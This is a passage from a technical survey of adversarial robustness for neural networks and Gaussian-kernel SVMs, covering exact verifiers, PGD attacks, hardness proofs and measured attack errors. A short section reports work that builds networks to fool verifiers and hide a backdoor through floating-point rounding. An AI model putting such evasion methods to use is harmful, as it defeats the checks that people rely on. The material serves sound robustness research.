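4. Split: otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two regions, one where it is off and one where it is on. Tighten the bounds l and u of the other units where possible, and return to step 1.
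5. Stop: if no regions remain, no adversarial example exists.

On the three-unit network, the first relaxed problem gives a lower bound of −1.15, at x = 0.5. The network's actual score there is 0.5, so the search has found neither a proof nor an adversarial example. It then splits on the third unit, which is off when x is at most 1. With that unit off, the lower bound rises to 0.24, so the search discards the region without determining whether the first two units are on. When the third unit is on, x lies between 1 and 1.5, so all three units are on and the score is exactly 4 − 3x. The minimum is −0.5, at x = 1.5. This point is an adversarial example, so the search stops after three linear programs. With a smaller budget of 1.1, the same split gives lower bounds of 0.26 and 0.1. Both are positive, which proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget.

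Current verifiers usually run PGD or a similar attack before branch and bound, because a single adversarial example ends the search. Branch and bound is then needed only for the inputs on which the attack failed. When the goal is to find the minimum adversarial distance, the solver can ignore anything farther away than the adversarial example the attack found.

### Reluplex, MIPVerify and α,β-CROWN

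Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats each hidden unit's input p and output q as separate variables and first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints alone. It then repairs the pairs that violate q = max(0, p), one at a time. Reluplex splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only if its pair keeps needing repair, so many units may never need to be split.

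MIPVerify, the tool from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, passes the encoding above to a general-purpose solver. Most of its speed comes from tight bounds l and u. The quickest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. This ignores that all the units depend on the same input. Suppose two hidden units both receive x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. The relaxed linear program uses the same x for both units and gives −0.5 to 0.5.

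Linear programs take longer, so MIPVerify uses interval arithmetic first and solves linear programs only for units that might still be unstable. On an MNIST network with 4,804 hidden units and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, this cut the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. The average rose to 58 seconds when MIPVerify calculated the bounds over all valid images instead of only those within the budget, and to 4,598 seconds when it replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in absolute value. MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding minimum L-infinity distances for small MNIST networks.

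The more recent α,β-CROWN mostly avoids using a linear-programming solver. It bounds the score by carrying linear functions backwards through the network. When it needs to bound the output of an unstable unit, it uses the straight line from the relaxed problem as the upper bound and αp as the lower bound, with α between 0 and 1. Every such α gives a valid bound on the score, and the program uses gradient ascent to search for one that gives a high bound. In the first region of the three-unit example, only the second unit needs an α. An α of 0 gives a bound of −2.5, 1 gives −2.2, and 0.673 gives −1.15, which matches the linear program's bound.

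The β in the name accounts for splits. Where the third unit is off, its input x − 1 is at most zero, so adding β(x − 1) with β ≥ 0 never raises the score in that region. The minimum of the sum over the original range of x is therefore still a lower bound on the score in the smaller region. Gradient ascent tunes β along with α. All these steps are matrix operations, so a graphics processor can bound many regions at once.

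### Bounding the score of a Gaussian-kernel SVM

A Gaussian bump is curved everywhere, so no choice of binary variables makes an SVM's score linear. But a single bump is easy to bound over a box, a region where each coordinate has a lower and an upper limit. Within the box, the bump is highest at the point nearest the bump's centre and lowest at the point farthest from it.

The verifier can find both distances one coordinate at a time. If the centre's coordinate lies within the box's limits, the nearest distance in that coordinate is 0, and otherwise it is the distance to the closer limit. The farthest distance is the distance to the farther limit. Adding the squared nearest distances over all coordinates gives dᵢ², and adding the squared farthest distances gives Dᵢ². The bump centred at xᵢ therefore lies between exp(−γDᵢ²) and exp(−γdᵢ²) everywhere in the box.

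A lower bound on the whole score takes the lowest value of every positive bump and the highest value of every negative one:

f(x) ≥ b + Σ₊ αᵢ exp(−γDᵢ²) − Σ₋ αᵢ exp(−γdᵢ²)

Σ₊ sums over the support vectors with label +1 and Σ₋ over those with label −1. Swapping Dᵢ and dᵢ gives an upper bound.

The two-point SVM from the first section has a positive bump at 0, a negative bump at 3 and γ = 1. With the original input at −0.5 and a budget of 2.5, x can range from −3 to 2. Branch and bound now halves the range of x instead of splitting on hidden units, and tests the midpoint of every box it cannot discard.

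| Range of x | Lower bound | Score at midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 2 | −0.37 | 0.78 | Split |
| −3 to −0.5 | 0.0001 | | Discard |
| −0.5 to 2 | −0.35 | 0.56 | Split |
| −0.5 to 0.75 | 0.56 | | Discard |
| 0.75 to 2 | −0.35 | 0.08 | Split |
| 0.75 to 1.375 | 0.08 | | Discard |
| 1.375 to 2 | −0.35 | −0.12 | Adversarial example |

Gradient descent from −0.5 moves left into the range from −3 to −0.5, which the exact search discards after one split. With a budget of 1.9, one split gives two boxes with positive lower bounds, which proves that no adversarial example exists.

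The first bound is loose because it combines values from different inputs. Between −3 and 2, the positive bump is lowest at −3 and the negative bump is highest at 2, but x cannot equal both. As the boxes shrink, the nearest and farthest points approach each other and the bound approaches the true score.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) applies branch and bound to Gaussian process classifiers, which are closely related to Gaussian-kernel SVMs. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method. A Gaussian process classifier calculates class probabilities from a mean function and a variance, which measures the model's uncertainty. The mean function is a weighted sum of kernel terms centred on the training points, so with a Gaussian kernel it has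 the same form as the SVM score without the constant b. At each step, the algorithm takes the box with the lowest lower bound and halves it along a randomly chosen coordinate.

Patanè and colleagues replace the nearest-and-farthest bound with one that is tighter when bumps overlap. They bound each kernel term above and below by a straight line in a quantity that is a sum over coordinates, such as the squared distance to the centre of a Gaussian bump. They then add up the lines and bound the total over the box, so every term refers to the same x. For example, suppose a positive bump of height 1 and a negative bump of height 0.9 are both centred at 0, with γ = 1 and x between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0.04. The nearest-and-farthest bound is −0.53, because it pairs the positive bump at x = 1 with the negative bump at x = 0. Bounding the positive bump from below by its tangent at a squared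 distance of 0.5, and the negative bump by the line joining its end values, gives −0.03. With the straight-line bound, one split might be enough to decide a box like this, whereas the nearest-and-farthest bound would need several.

The region allowed by an L-infinity budget is itself a box. For L1 and L2 budgets, the search can start from a box that encloses the allowed region, discard any smaller box that lies wholly outside that region, and accept a misclassified point only if it lies inside the region.

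### Why the answer has a tolerance

In a linear region of a ReLU network, a linear program finds the lowest score exactly, apart from rounding. No general formula gives the lowest point of the sum of Gaussian bumps in a Gaussian-kernel SVM, so the search can only narrow the gap between its lower bound and the lowest score it has found at an actual input. Patanè and colleagues prove that their search brings this gap below any chosen tolerance in finitely many steps.

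If the lower bound is positive by then, the search has proved robustness, and if the lowest score found is negative, it has found an adversarial example. If the lower bound is negative and the lowest score found is positive, the search has shown only that the true minimum is within the tolerance of zero. A tolerance smaller than the distance from the true minimum to zero would rule out this third outcome, but nobody knows that distance beforehand. For the two-point SVM with a budget of exactly 2, the lowest score is 0, at x = 1.5, so splitting can never produce a positive lower bound or a negative score.

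### What exact search costs

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Turning a satisfiability problem into a network shows why verification is so hard. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". No known method solves every such problem quickly. In the network, each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the score has two parts.

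- For each clause, add max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of xᵢ for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. This is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- For each variable, add xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1). This is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false.

The total reaches 0 if some choice makes every clause true, and otherwise is at least 1 everywhere. After subtracting 0.5, the score is negative somewhere exactly when the clauses can all be true together. The inputs fill an L-infinity region with a budget of 0.5 around the point where every xᵢ is 0.5, so a fast exact verifier would also solve satisfiability quickly. Approximate verification is hard too. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust distance.

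This describes the worst case. For trained networks, the number of unstable units predicts search time better than the total number of units. The figures below are averages for MIPVerify on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the loss.

| Network | Hidden units | Unstable units | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
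| Convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, another certified method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. On the first network, the bounds settled more than 95% of the images without any branching. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify, and so can setting some of its weights to zero afterwards. In the 500-unit network, zeroing 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights cut the average time from 312 to 70 seconds and raised the ordinary test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

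The largest network in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* had 107,496 hidden units and classified CIFAR-10 images. MIPVerify reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images, but the network mislabelled 73% of them before any perturbation, and those need no search. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete verifiers scale to CIFAR-10 at most. Incomplete verifiers with certain guarantees scale to Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes. Those with guarantees that hold only with high probability scale to the full ImageNet, but they apply to classifiers that average their answers over random noise. Verifiers that run on graphics processors have since scaled further. What they can verify still depends on the training method and the budget, so the number of units is a poor guide.

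For a Gaussian-kernel SVM, the main obstacle is the number of input features. Bounding one box takes a single pass over the support vectors, so the time grows in proportion to their number. But halving every coordinate once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d features, which is 1,024 for ten features and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A larger γ makes this worse because it narrows the Gaussian bumps, which then change more across a box, so the search needs smaller boxes.

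Blaas and colleagues measured how the search time grows with the number of pixels that can change. They used Gaussian processes that distinguished 3s from 8s in images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and let only one to ten selected pixels change. When each could change by up to 0.25, the average time on a laptop rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds beyond seven pixels. When each could change by up to 0.125, ten pixels still took only a few seconds. An SVM should be quicker per box, because these times include bounding the variance, which an SVM does not have, and Patanè and colleagues note that the mean alone is much faster to bound. The time would still grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

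### When an exact answer can be incomplete or wrong

A complete verifier that runs out of time can leave an image undecided, just as an incomplete one can. On the 500-unit network above, MIPVerify reached its time limit on 16% of the images, so the network's robust accuracy could only be placed between 69.2% and 85.6%. An incomplete verifier built for that network's training method certified 372 of the images on which MIPVerify timed out. Timeouts also depend on the underlying solver. For the 4,804-unit network with certified training, the commercial solver Gurobi decided every image, while the free solver GLPK timed out on almost 4% of them.

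Solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. Suppose a solver treats z = 0.00001 as zero and a hidden unit has an upper bound u of 10,000. The inequality q ≤ uz then allows a unit that should be off to output 0.1, which could change the label. Tighter bounds reduce this error and also speed up the search.

The verified model and the deployed one may also do different arithmetic. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, point out that some verification tools give guarantees that are valid only for real numbers. These guarantees don't cover the floating-point arithmetic that computers use, which rounds after each operation. In single precision, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

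Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited this in 2021. They built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier calculated, and showed that the same method could hide a backdoor from the verifier. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had already found adversarial examples in ordinary trained networks for inputs that a complete verifier had certified as robust.

Running the deployed model on an adversarial example is enough to check it, but there is no such simple test for a proof of robustness. One precaution is to accept the proof only if the lower bound exceeds zero by more than the largest possible rounding error. This precaution matters for the two-point SVM, where one discarded box had a lower bound of only 0.0001. But the rounding error depends on the machine and the order it adds numbers in. In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks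 that behave differently depending on such details, and every verifier they tested gave guarantees that failed in deployment.

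## What mathematics says about local search

PGD's general guarantees are much weaker than those of exact search. If the score is smooth and the steps are small enough, the attack eventually stops moving, but it may stop far from the best point. Stronger guarantees exist only for linear models and some special networks.

### What PGD is certain to reach

Suppose there are two classes and the attacker wants to lower the score f of an input with label +1. In the simplest version of PGD, each step is η times the gradient, followed by the projection. Let s be the resulting move from x. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then

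f(x + s) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·s + (β/2)‖s‖²

Because the budget region is convex, each projected move s satisfies ∇f(x)·s ≤ −‖s‖²/η. With η = 1/β, the two inequalities imply that each move lowers the score by at least (β/2)‖s‖². The score can't fall below its minimum over the region, so the moves must shrink towards zero. If the score starts D above that minimum, at least one of the first K moves has length at most √(2D/(βK)).

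A point from which PGD no longer moves is a stationary point. It may be the best point in the region, a local optimum with a much better point elsewhere, or a saddle point, where the score rises in some directions and falls in others.

For a Gaussian-kernel SVM, β is at most 2γΣαᵢ, so a suitable step size always exists. A ReLU network's gradient jumps, so no finite β covers the whole region and the argument fails. The argument also fails for steps of fixed length, which can move the attack back and forth across a stationary point until the attacker shortens them.

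For a linear model with two classes, every stationary point is a global optimum, and PGD finds one quickly. With more classes, this guarantee holds only if the attacker targets one rival class at a time. Suppose two rivals have margins of −0.1 − 0.05x and −1 + 2x over the correct class, and the attack starts at x = 0 and can change x by at most 1. PGD on the larger margin moves x to −1, where the first rival still loses by 0.05, and misses the adversarial example at x = 1, where the second rival wins by 1.

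*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result for a network with one hidden layer and random weights. The network's activation function is softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU. The attacker has an L2 budget and maximises the squared difference between the network's output and the correct value. If the network is wide enough and the budget and step size are small enough, then with high probability PGD gets close to a local maximum of this loss in at most a constant multiple of 1/η² steps.

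The proof shows that the gradient never vanishes inside the L2 ball, so the attack reaches the surface. No stationary point on the surface is a saddle point, and an attack from a random start avoids the points where the loss is lowest. Below a certain budget, the gradient points in almost the same direction everywhere in the ball, so the network behaves almost like a linear model and the surface has only one local maximum, which is therefore the global maximum.

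These conditions are far from ordinary practice. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as d^2.5 for d input features, which is about 17 million for the 784 pixels of MNIST. The result also applies only before training. Deng and colleagues expect the attack to slow down as training reduces the loss, because the gradient shrinks as the loss does. In their experiments on a convolutional MNIST network, PGD had much more difficulty escaping points of low loss after many epochs of adversarial training than after a few.

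### A Gaussian-kernel SVM on which PGD fails

Consider an SVM with a positive bump at 0 and a negative bump at 2:

f(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²)

The original input is −0.2, with label +1. The budget is 1.5, so the attacker can reach any point from −1.7 to 1.3. The score at −0.2 is 0.95 and the slope is 0.35, so gradient descent moves left. With steps of 0.3, the attack proceeds as follows.

| Step | x | Score |
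|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.53 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.14 |
| 5 | −1.7 | 0.056 |

The slope is still positive at −1.7, so every further step leaves the region and the projection brings it back. PGD stops there with a positive score and finds no adversarial example, although the score is negative from just above 1 to the region's upper limit of 1.3, where it is −0.43. Plain gradient steps with η = 0.25 satisfy the convergence guarantee above and also end at −1.7.

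Exact search starts with the whole interval. The positive bump is at least 0.056 there and the negative bump at most 0.613, which gives a lower bound of −0.56. This bound is inconclusive, so the search splits the interval at its midpoint, −0.2.

- Between −1.7 and −0.2, the positive bump is at least 0.056 and the negative bump at most 0.008. The lower bound is 0.048, so this half contains no adversarial example.
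- Between −0.2 and 1.3, the positive bump is at least 0.185 and the negative bump at most 0.613. The lower bound is −0.43. Both extremes occur at x = 1.3, so the bound is the actual score there, and 1.3 is an adversarial example.

One split is therefore enough if the search tests the point that gives the bound. Testing only midpoints, as in the earlier SVM example, would take two more splits.

Whether PGD fails on this SVM depends on γ, which is 1 above. Han and Rubinstein derive the value at which the slope changes sign. If two support vectors of opposite classes have equal weights and lie on the same side of a one-dimensional input, at distances r₁ and r₂, it is

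γ = ln(r₂/r₁) / (r₂² − r₁²)

Here the distances are 0.2 and 2.2, which gives γ = 0.50. With γ = 0.4, descent from −0.2 moves right and succeeds. The decision boundary stays at 1 for every γ because the two bumps have equal weights. The minimum adversarial distance is therefore 1.2 for both γ = 0.4 and γ = 1, but a PGD evaluation would make the SVM with γ = 1 look more robust.

### A ReLU network with no slope at the start

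The network

f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

has one hidden unit. With an original input of 0 and a budget of 1.2, the unit is off at the start, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD never moves. Yet the score is negative above x = 1 and reaches −0.4 at 1.2.

Exact search needs only one linear program. The unit's input lies between −1.7 and 0.7, and the relaxed problem reaches its minimum of −0.4 at x = 1.2. The network's real score there is also −0.4, so the search stops without splitting.

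### What restarts buy

Starting from a random point instead of the original input would help in both examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* explains that PGD succeeds exactly when it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the set of starting points that lead to it. The chance p that one random start succeeds is therefore the share of the allowed region that these basins cover. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

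In the SVM example, the score peaks at about −0.03, and descent succeeds from any point to the right of the peak. The share of starting points that succeed is (1.3 + 0.03)/3, or 0.44, so five runs all fail about 5% of the time. In the ReLU example, a run succeeds if it starts above 0.5, so the share is 0.7/2.4, or 0.29.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that ten runs all fail | Runs for a 95% chance of success |
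|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (SVM example) | 0.3% | 6 |
| 0.29 (ReLU example) | 3% | 9 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 99.999% | about 3 million |

The attacker doesn't know p but can bound it from failed runs. If n runs all fail, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence when n is large. Ten failures rule out only values above 0.26 at that confidence, so the basins could still cover a quarter of the allowed region.

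In high dimensions, p can be extremely small when many coordinates must all start in the right range. A basin that spans 90% of the allowed range in each of 784 coordinates covers only 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of an L-infinity region, or about 10⁻³⁶. But on a two-class linear model with an adversarial example within the budget, every starting point leads to one, regardless of the number of coordinates.

### Why similar results can all be wrong

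Mądry and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for trusting restarts. They ran the attack 100,000 times on each image, and the runs ended at very similar losses. The end points were far apart, and the changes from the original image were nearly at right angles to one another. The attack had therefore found many different local maxima, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

A better maximum may exist even when restarts keep finding similar ones, because the chance of finding a maximum is proportional to the size of its basin. For each image, the 100,000 runs make it unlikely that better maxima have basins covering more than about 0.003% of the region, but the runs could easily have missed smaller basins.

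A constructed example shows how misleading the similarity can be. The input has 100 coordinates, and the score is 0.35 plus the average of f over all coordinates, where f is the one-dimensional function from the SVM example. Each coordinate of the original input is −0.2, and the L-infinity budget is 1.5. Under L-infinity, PGD uses only the sign of each coordinate's slope, so it moves every coordinate independently. From a random start, each coordinate ends at 1.3 with probability 0.44 and at −1.7 otherwise.

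The final score averages 0.19, with a standard deviation of only 0.024 because the good and bad coordinates average out. The end points are far apart and the changes are nearly at right angles to each other, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. But the lowest possible score is −0.08, with every coordinate at 1.3. A run finds an adversarial example only if at least 84 of the 100 coordinates reach 1.3, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. All 100,000 restarts would almost certainly fail, with very similar final scores. Exact search could minimise the score over each coordinate separately and find the lowest score at once.

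Nothing suggests that trained image networks have this simple structure. The example shows only that the pattern Mądry and colleagues observed can occur even when a much better optimum exists that restarts would never find.

### How the attack fails

PGD can miss an adversarial example in several ways, and each has a different remedy.

- The score can be flat. This happens in a ReLU network when the relevant units are off, and in a Gaussian-kernel SVM far from the support vectors. Single-precision arithmetic rounds exp(−γr²) to zero once γr² exceeds about 104, so with γ = 100 a support vector more than 1.02 away has no effect on the gradient. Random restarts help if enough of the region has a usable slope.
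- The slope can lead away from the decision boundary, as in the SVM example. With several classes, Han and Rubinstein note, the attack can lower the two highest scores together without ever changing their order. Restarts can help here too, as can starting from an input of another class.
- The loss can saturate while the score still has a steep slope, as cross-entropy does when the model is almost certain of the correct class. A margin loss usually avoids this.
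- The adversarial region can be narrow. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe an MNIST image whose adversarial example lies in a corner of the L-infinity region. Steps that stay too long can bounce between the edges without reaching such a corner. Smaller steps help with this, but in the same case the gradient over much of the region also pointed elsewhere.

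### How hard it is to get close

Finding an adversarial example that is even nearly the closest is hard in the worst case for ReLU networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the minimum L1 distance to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons, although the theorem concerns growing networks, not any particular size.

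The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain every element. In the simplest version, each set becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and each element becomes a hidden unit whose output is 1 if the attacker has chosen a set containing it. For an element that belongs to sets A and B, the output is

1 − max(0, 1 − u_A − u_B)

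The label changes only when every element's output is 1. Starting from all zeros, each chosen set adds 1 to the L1 norm, so the minimum adversarial distance equals the size of the smallest cover. For example, the distance is 2 for the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}. A fast algorithm for approximating the distance would therefore approximate set cover equally well. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues give a separate proof for real-valued inputs.

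PGD with a fixed start and a polynomial number of steps runs in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, there are networks on which it either finds nothing or returns an L1 distance far above the minimum. Under L-infinity, with valid inputs between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor unless P = NP. This is because the satisfiability network from the previous section has an adversarial example at distance 0.5 if the clauses can all be true together, and none otherwise. An algorithm with such a guarantee would distinguish these cases and so solve satisfiability.

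Less is known about Gaussian-kernel SVMs. The closest well-studied problem is finding the highest point of a sum of positive Gaussian bumps, which statisticians call the mode of a kernel density estimate. The usual method, mean-shift, is a variant of gradient ascent, and *Finding the Mode of a Kernel Density Estimate* (2019) notes that it may miss the global optimum. *Dimensionality Reduction for General KDE Mode Finding* (Luo, Musco and Widdershoven, 2023) adds that mean-shift often works well in practice but can fail on natural problems.

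Luo and colleagues knew of no algorithm for Gaussian bumps whose running time is polynomial in both the number of bumps and the number of dimensions, even for an approximate answer. Some algorithms have a guarantee, but one of them takes time that grows like 2 to the power of (log n)² for n bumps, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bumps, ignoring constants. Luo and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for box kernels, which equal 1 near their centre and 0 elsewhere, but left the Gaussian case open.

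The attacker's problem differs from mode finding because an SVM has bumps of both signs and the attacker needs to know whether their sum crosses zero. A mode-finding algorithm guarantees a value within, for example, 1% of the maximum. Running it separately on the positive and negative bumps would not settle the sign of their difference, because the two sums can nearly cancel and can peak at different points.

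All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that difficult networks exist, but not that training produces them. A trained network may have few unstable units, or its score may be almost linear within a small budget. The favourable result of Deng and colleagues is also limited, since it covers only random weights. In tests, PGD has also missed adversarial examples on trained networks. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) used an attack based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, on a two-layer ReLU network for MNIST. The attack found adversarial examples for 30% of the sampled images on which PGD had failed.

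## Neural networks: attack distances measured against the true minimum

An attack's error can be measured on a trained network small enough for exact search, whereas worst-case theorems don't give the error on a particular network. For each input, a solver computes the true minimum adversarial distance, and the attack searches for the closest adversarial example. The error is the ratio of the attack's distance to the true minimum. A ratio of 1 means that the attack found the closest adversarial example, and a ratio of 1.12 means that it overstated the distance by 12%. Apart from the solver's tolerance, the ratio is never below 1.

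### One small network and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and colleagues trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of test images correctly. They trained a second copy on adversarial examples generated by PGD, following Mądry and colleagues. For each of ten test images and each of the nine other digits, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network classify the image as that digit. This gave 90 searches for each network under each of two norms, L-infinity and L1.

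They tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, not PGD. Carlini-Wagner has no fixed budget to project onto. It uses gradient descent to minimise the distance plus a weighted penalty, which stays positive until the target class has the highest score. Because it follows gradients, it can get stuck in some of the same ways as PGD, but its error does not measure PGD's error.

They used Reluplex to search for the exact distances, starting from the attack's distance and bisecting until the interval was narrower than 0.001. For L1, they wrote each absolute change |δ| as max(0, 2δ) − δ, which added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slowed the searches. They report how many searches finished but not how long the searches took. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* notes that Reluplex can take several hours to find one minimum distance on a network with only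 5 inputs and 300 hidden units.

The table covers only the searches that finished.

| Network and norm | Finished | Attack's mean distance | True mean distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

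The last column averages the reductions from the individual searches, so it differs from the reduction in the mean distance. Each reduction appears to be a percentage of the attack's distance. If exact search can cut a distance by 11.6%, that distance is about 13% above the minimum, which would explain why the paper gives "within 12%" in its introduction and 13% in its conclusion. Only six searches finished for L1 on the ordinary network, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

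Some individual errors were much larger. In many cases the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found, and at 40% the attack's distance is two thirds too large. When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly on that image for other targets too. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% below the attack's distance, depending on the target.

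In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example, as it did on the two-bump SVMs in earlier sections. A small step from the original image towards that example was enough to make the descent converge to it. Random steps before the descent did not help significantly, which also matters for PGD because it usually relies on random starting points to avoid bad local optima.

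Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to test whether adversarial training works. On the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the true mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overstated the distances on both networks by about the same proportion, so its estimate of the improvement was almost correct. In 7 of the 35 searches, adversarial training brought the closest adversarial example nearer, by 12.8% on average.

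Each of these distances is to a chosen wrong digit. An image's minimum adversarial distance is the smallest of its nine distances, and it may not have grown by the same factor.

### Seven attacks on eighteen networks

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, did test PGD, and on far more images (2,241 from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained three architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training that also encouraged stable hidden units and removed small weights. The 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters and modest accuracy, at most 96% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10. All distances are L-infinity distances to the nearest input of any other class.

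They ran seven attacks on every image:

- PGD
- the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD started from the original image
- the Carlini-Wagner attack
- DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the estimated boundary
- the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified input and follows the decision boundary towards the original
- the fast gradient sign method
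- uniform random noise

For attacks that need a budget, including PGD, the budget was first lowered in stages and then refined by bisection. In the stronger of the two main settings, PGD took 5,000 steps.

MIPVerify then computed the exact distance, using the shortest distance found by any attack as its starting upper bound. Its main run on each image could take up to two hours. Marro and Lombardi excluded the images for which it did not prove an optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

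The next table shows the results on MNIST with the strong settings, averaged over the nine networks. The distance for a pool of attacks is the shortest that any attack in the pool finds. The smallest change to a pixel in an 8-bit image is 1/255.

| Attacks | Average overstatement | Images within 1/255 of the true distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 11.0% | 52% | 0.975 |
| PGD and Carlini-Wagner | 8.0% | 61% | 0.986 |
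| PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge | 4.7% | 78% | 0.989 |
| All seven | 4.1% | 80% | 0.992 |

PGD's 11% error is close to what Carlini and colleagues found for a different attack on a different network. BIM's error was 10.9%, so PGD's random starting point made little difference to the average here.

Adding a different kind of attack helped much more. The Brendel-Bethge attack alone gave distances 18.5% too long, but adding it to PGD and Carlini-Wagner cut the error from 8.0% to 4.7%. It must have done well on many of the images where the other two did badly. Adding the fast gradient sign method and random noise made no measurable difference. On CIFAR-10, distances were 6.1% too long with DeepFool alone, 4.7% with DeepFool and PGD, and 2.2% with all seven attacks.

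Reducing the computation changed the pool's error only slightly. Marro and Lombardi repeated the attacks with faster settings, in which PGD took 200 steps and all the attacks together took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The pool's error rose from 4.1% to 4.7% on MNIST and fell from 2.2% to 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

For all six architectures, the pool's error was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The largest difference was on a small convolutional MNIST network, where the error rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. An evaluation based on the pool would exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training on that network, but only by about 4%.

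### Correcting a predictable error

Marro and Lombardi measured how predictable the attack's error was, because a predictable error can be corrected. If an attack always overstated the distance by exactly 10%, dividing its answer by 1.1 would give the true distance. For each network, they fitted a straight line that predicts the true distance from the attack's distance. R², the share of the variation between images that the line accounts for, averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10 with the full pool.

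They also fitted a more cautious line, meant to exceed the true distance for only 1% of images, and tested it on images left out of the fit. With the strong settings, it exceeded the true distance for between 0.9% and 1.2% of images on each of the 18 networks. With the faster settings, that share reached 4.1% on one CIFAR-10 network, so the correction can fail without warning.

Such a line gives an estimate, not a proof, and fitting it requires exact distances for the same network. It can save time when exact search is slow but possible, but a correction would be most useful when exact search never finishes, and in that case the line can't be fitted.

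### How the distances spread over a test set

The average error in distance isn't enough to tell how far off the robust accuracy will be, because that also depends on how many inputs have a true distance just below the budget.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how true distances vary across images. They tested 12 MNIST networks common in verification research on the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding those each network misclassified. For each image, a complete verifier searched a grid of L-infinity budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, for the largest budget at which it could prove the image safe. Each query had a limit of one hour. With two queries running at once, the search took almost two hours per training image on average.

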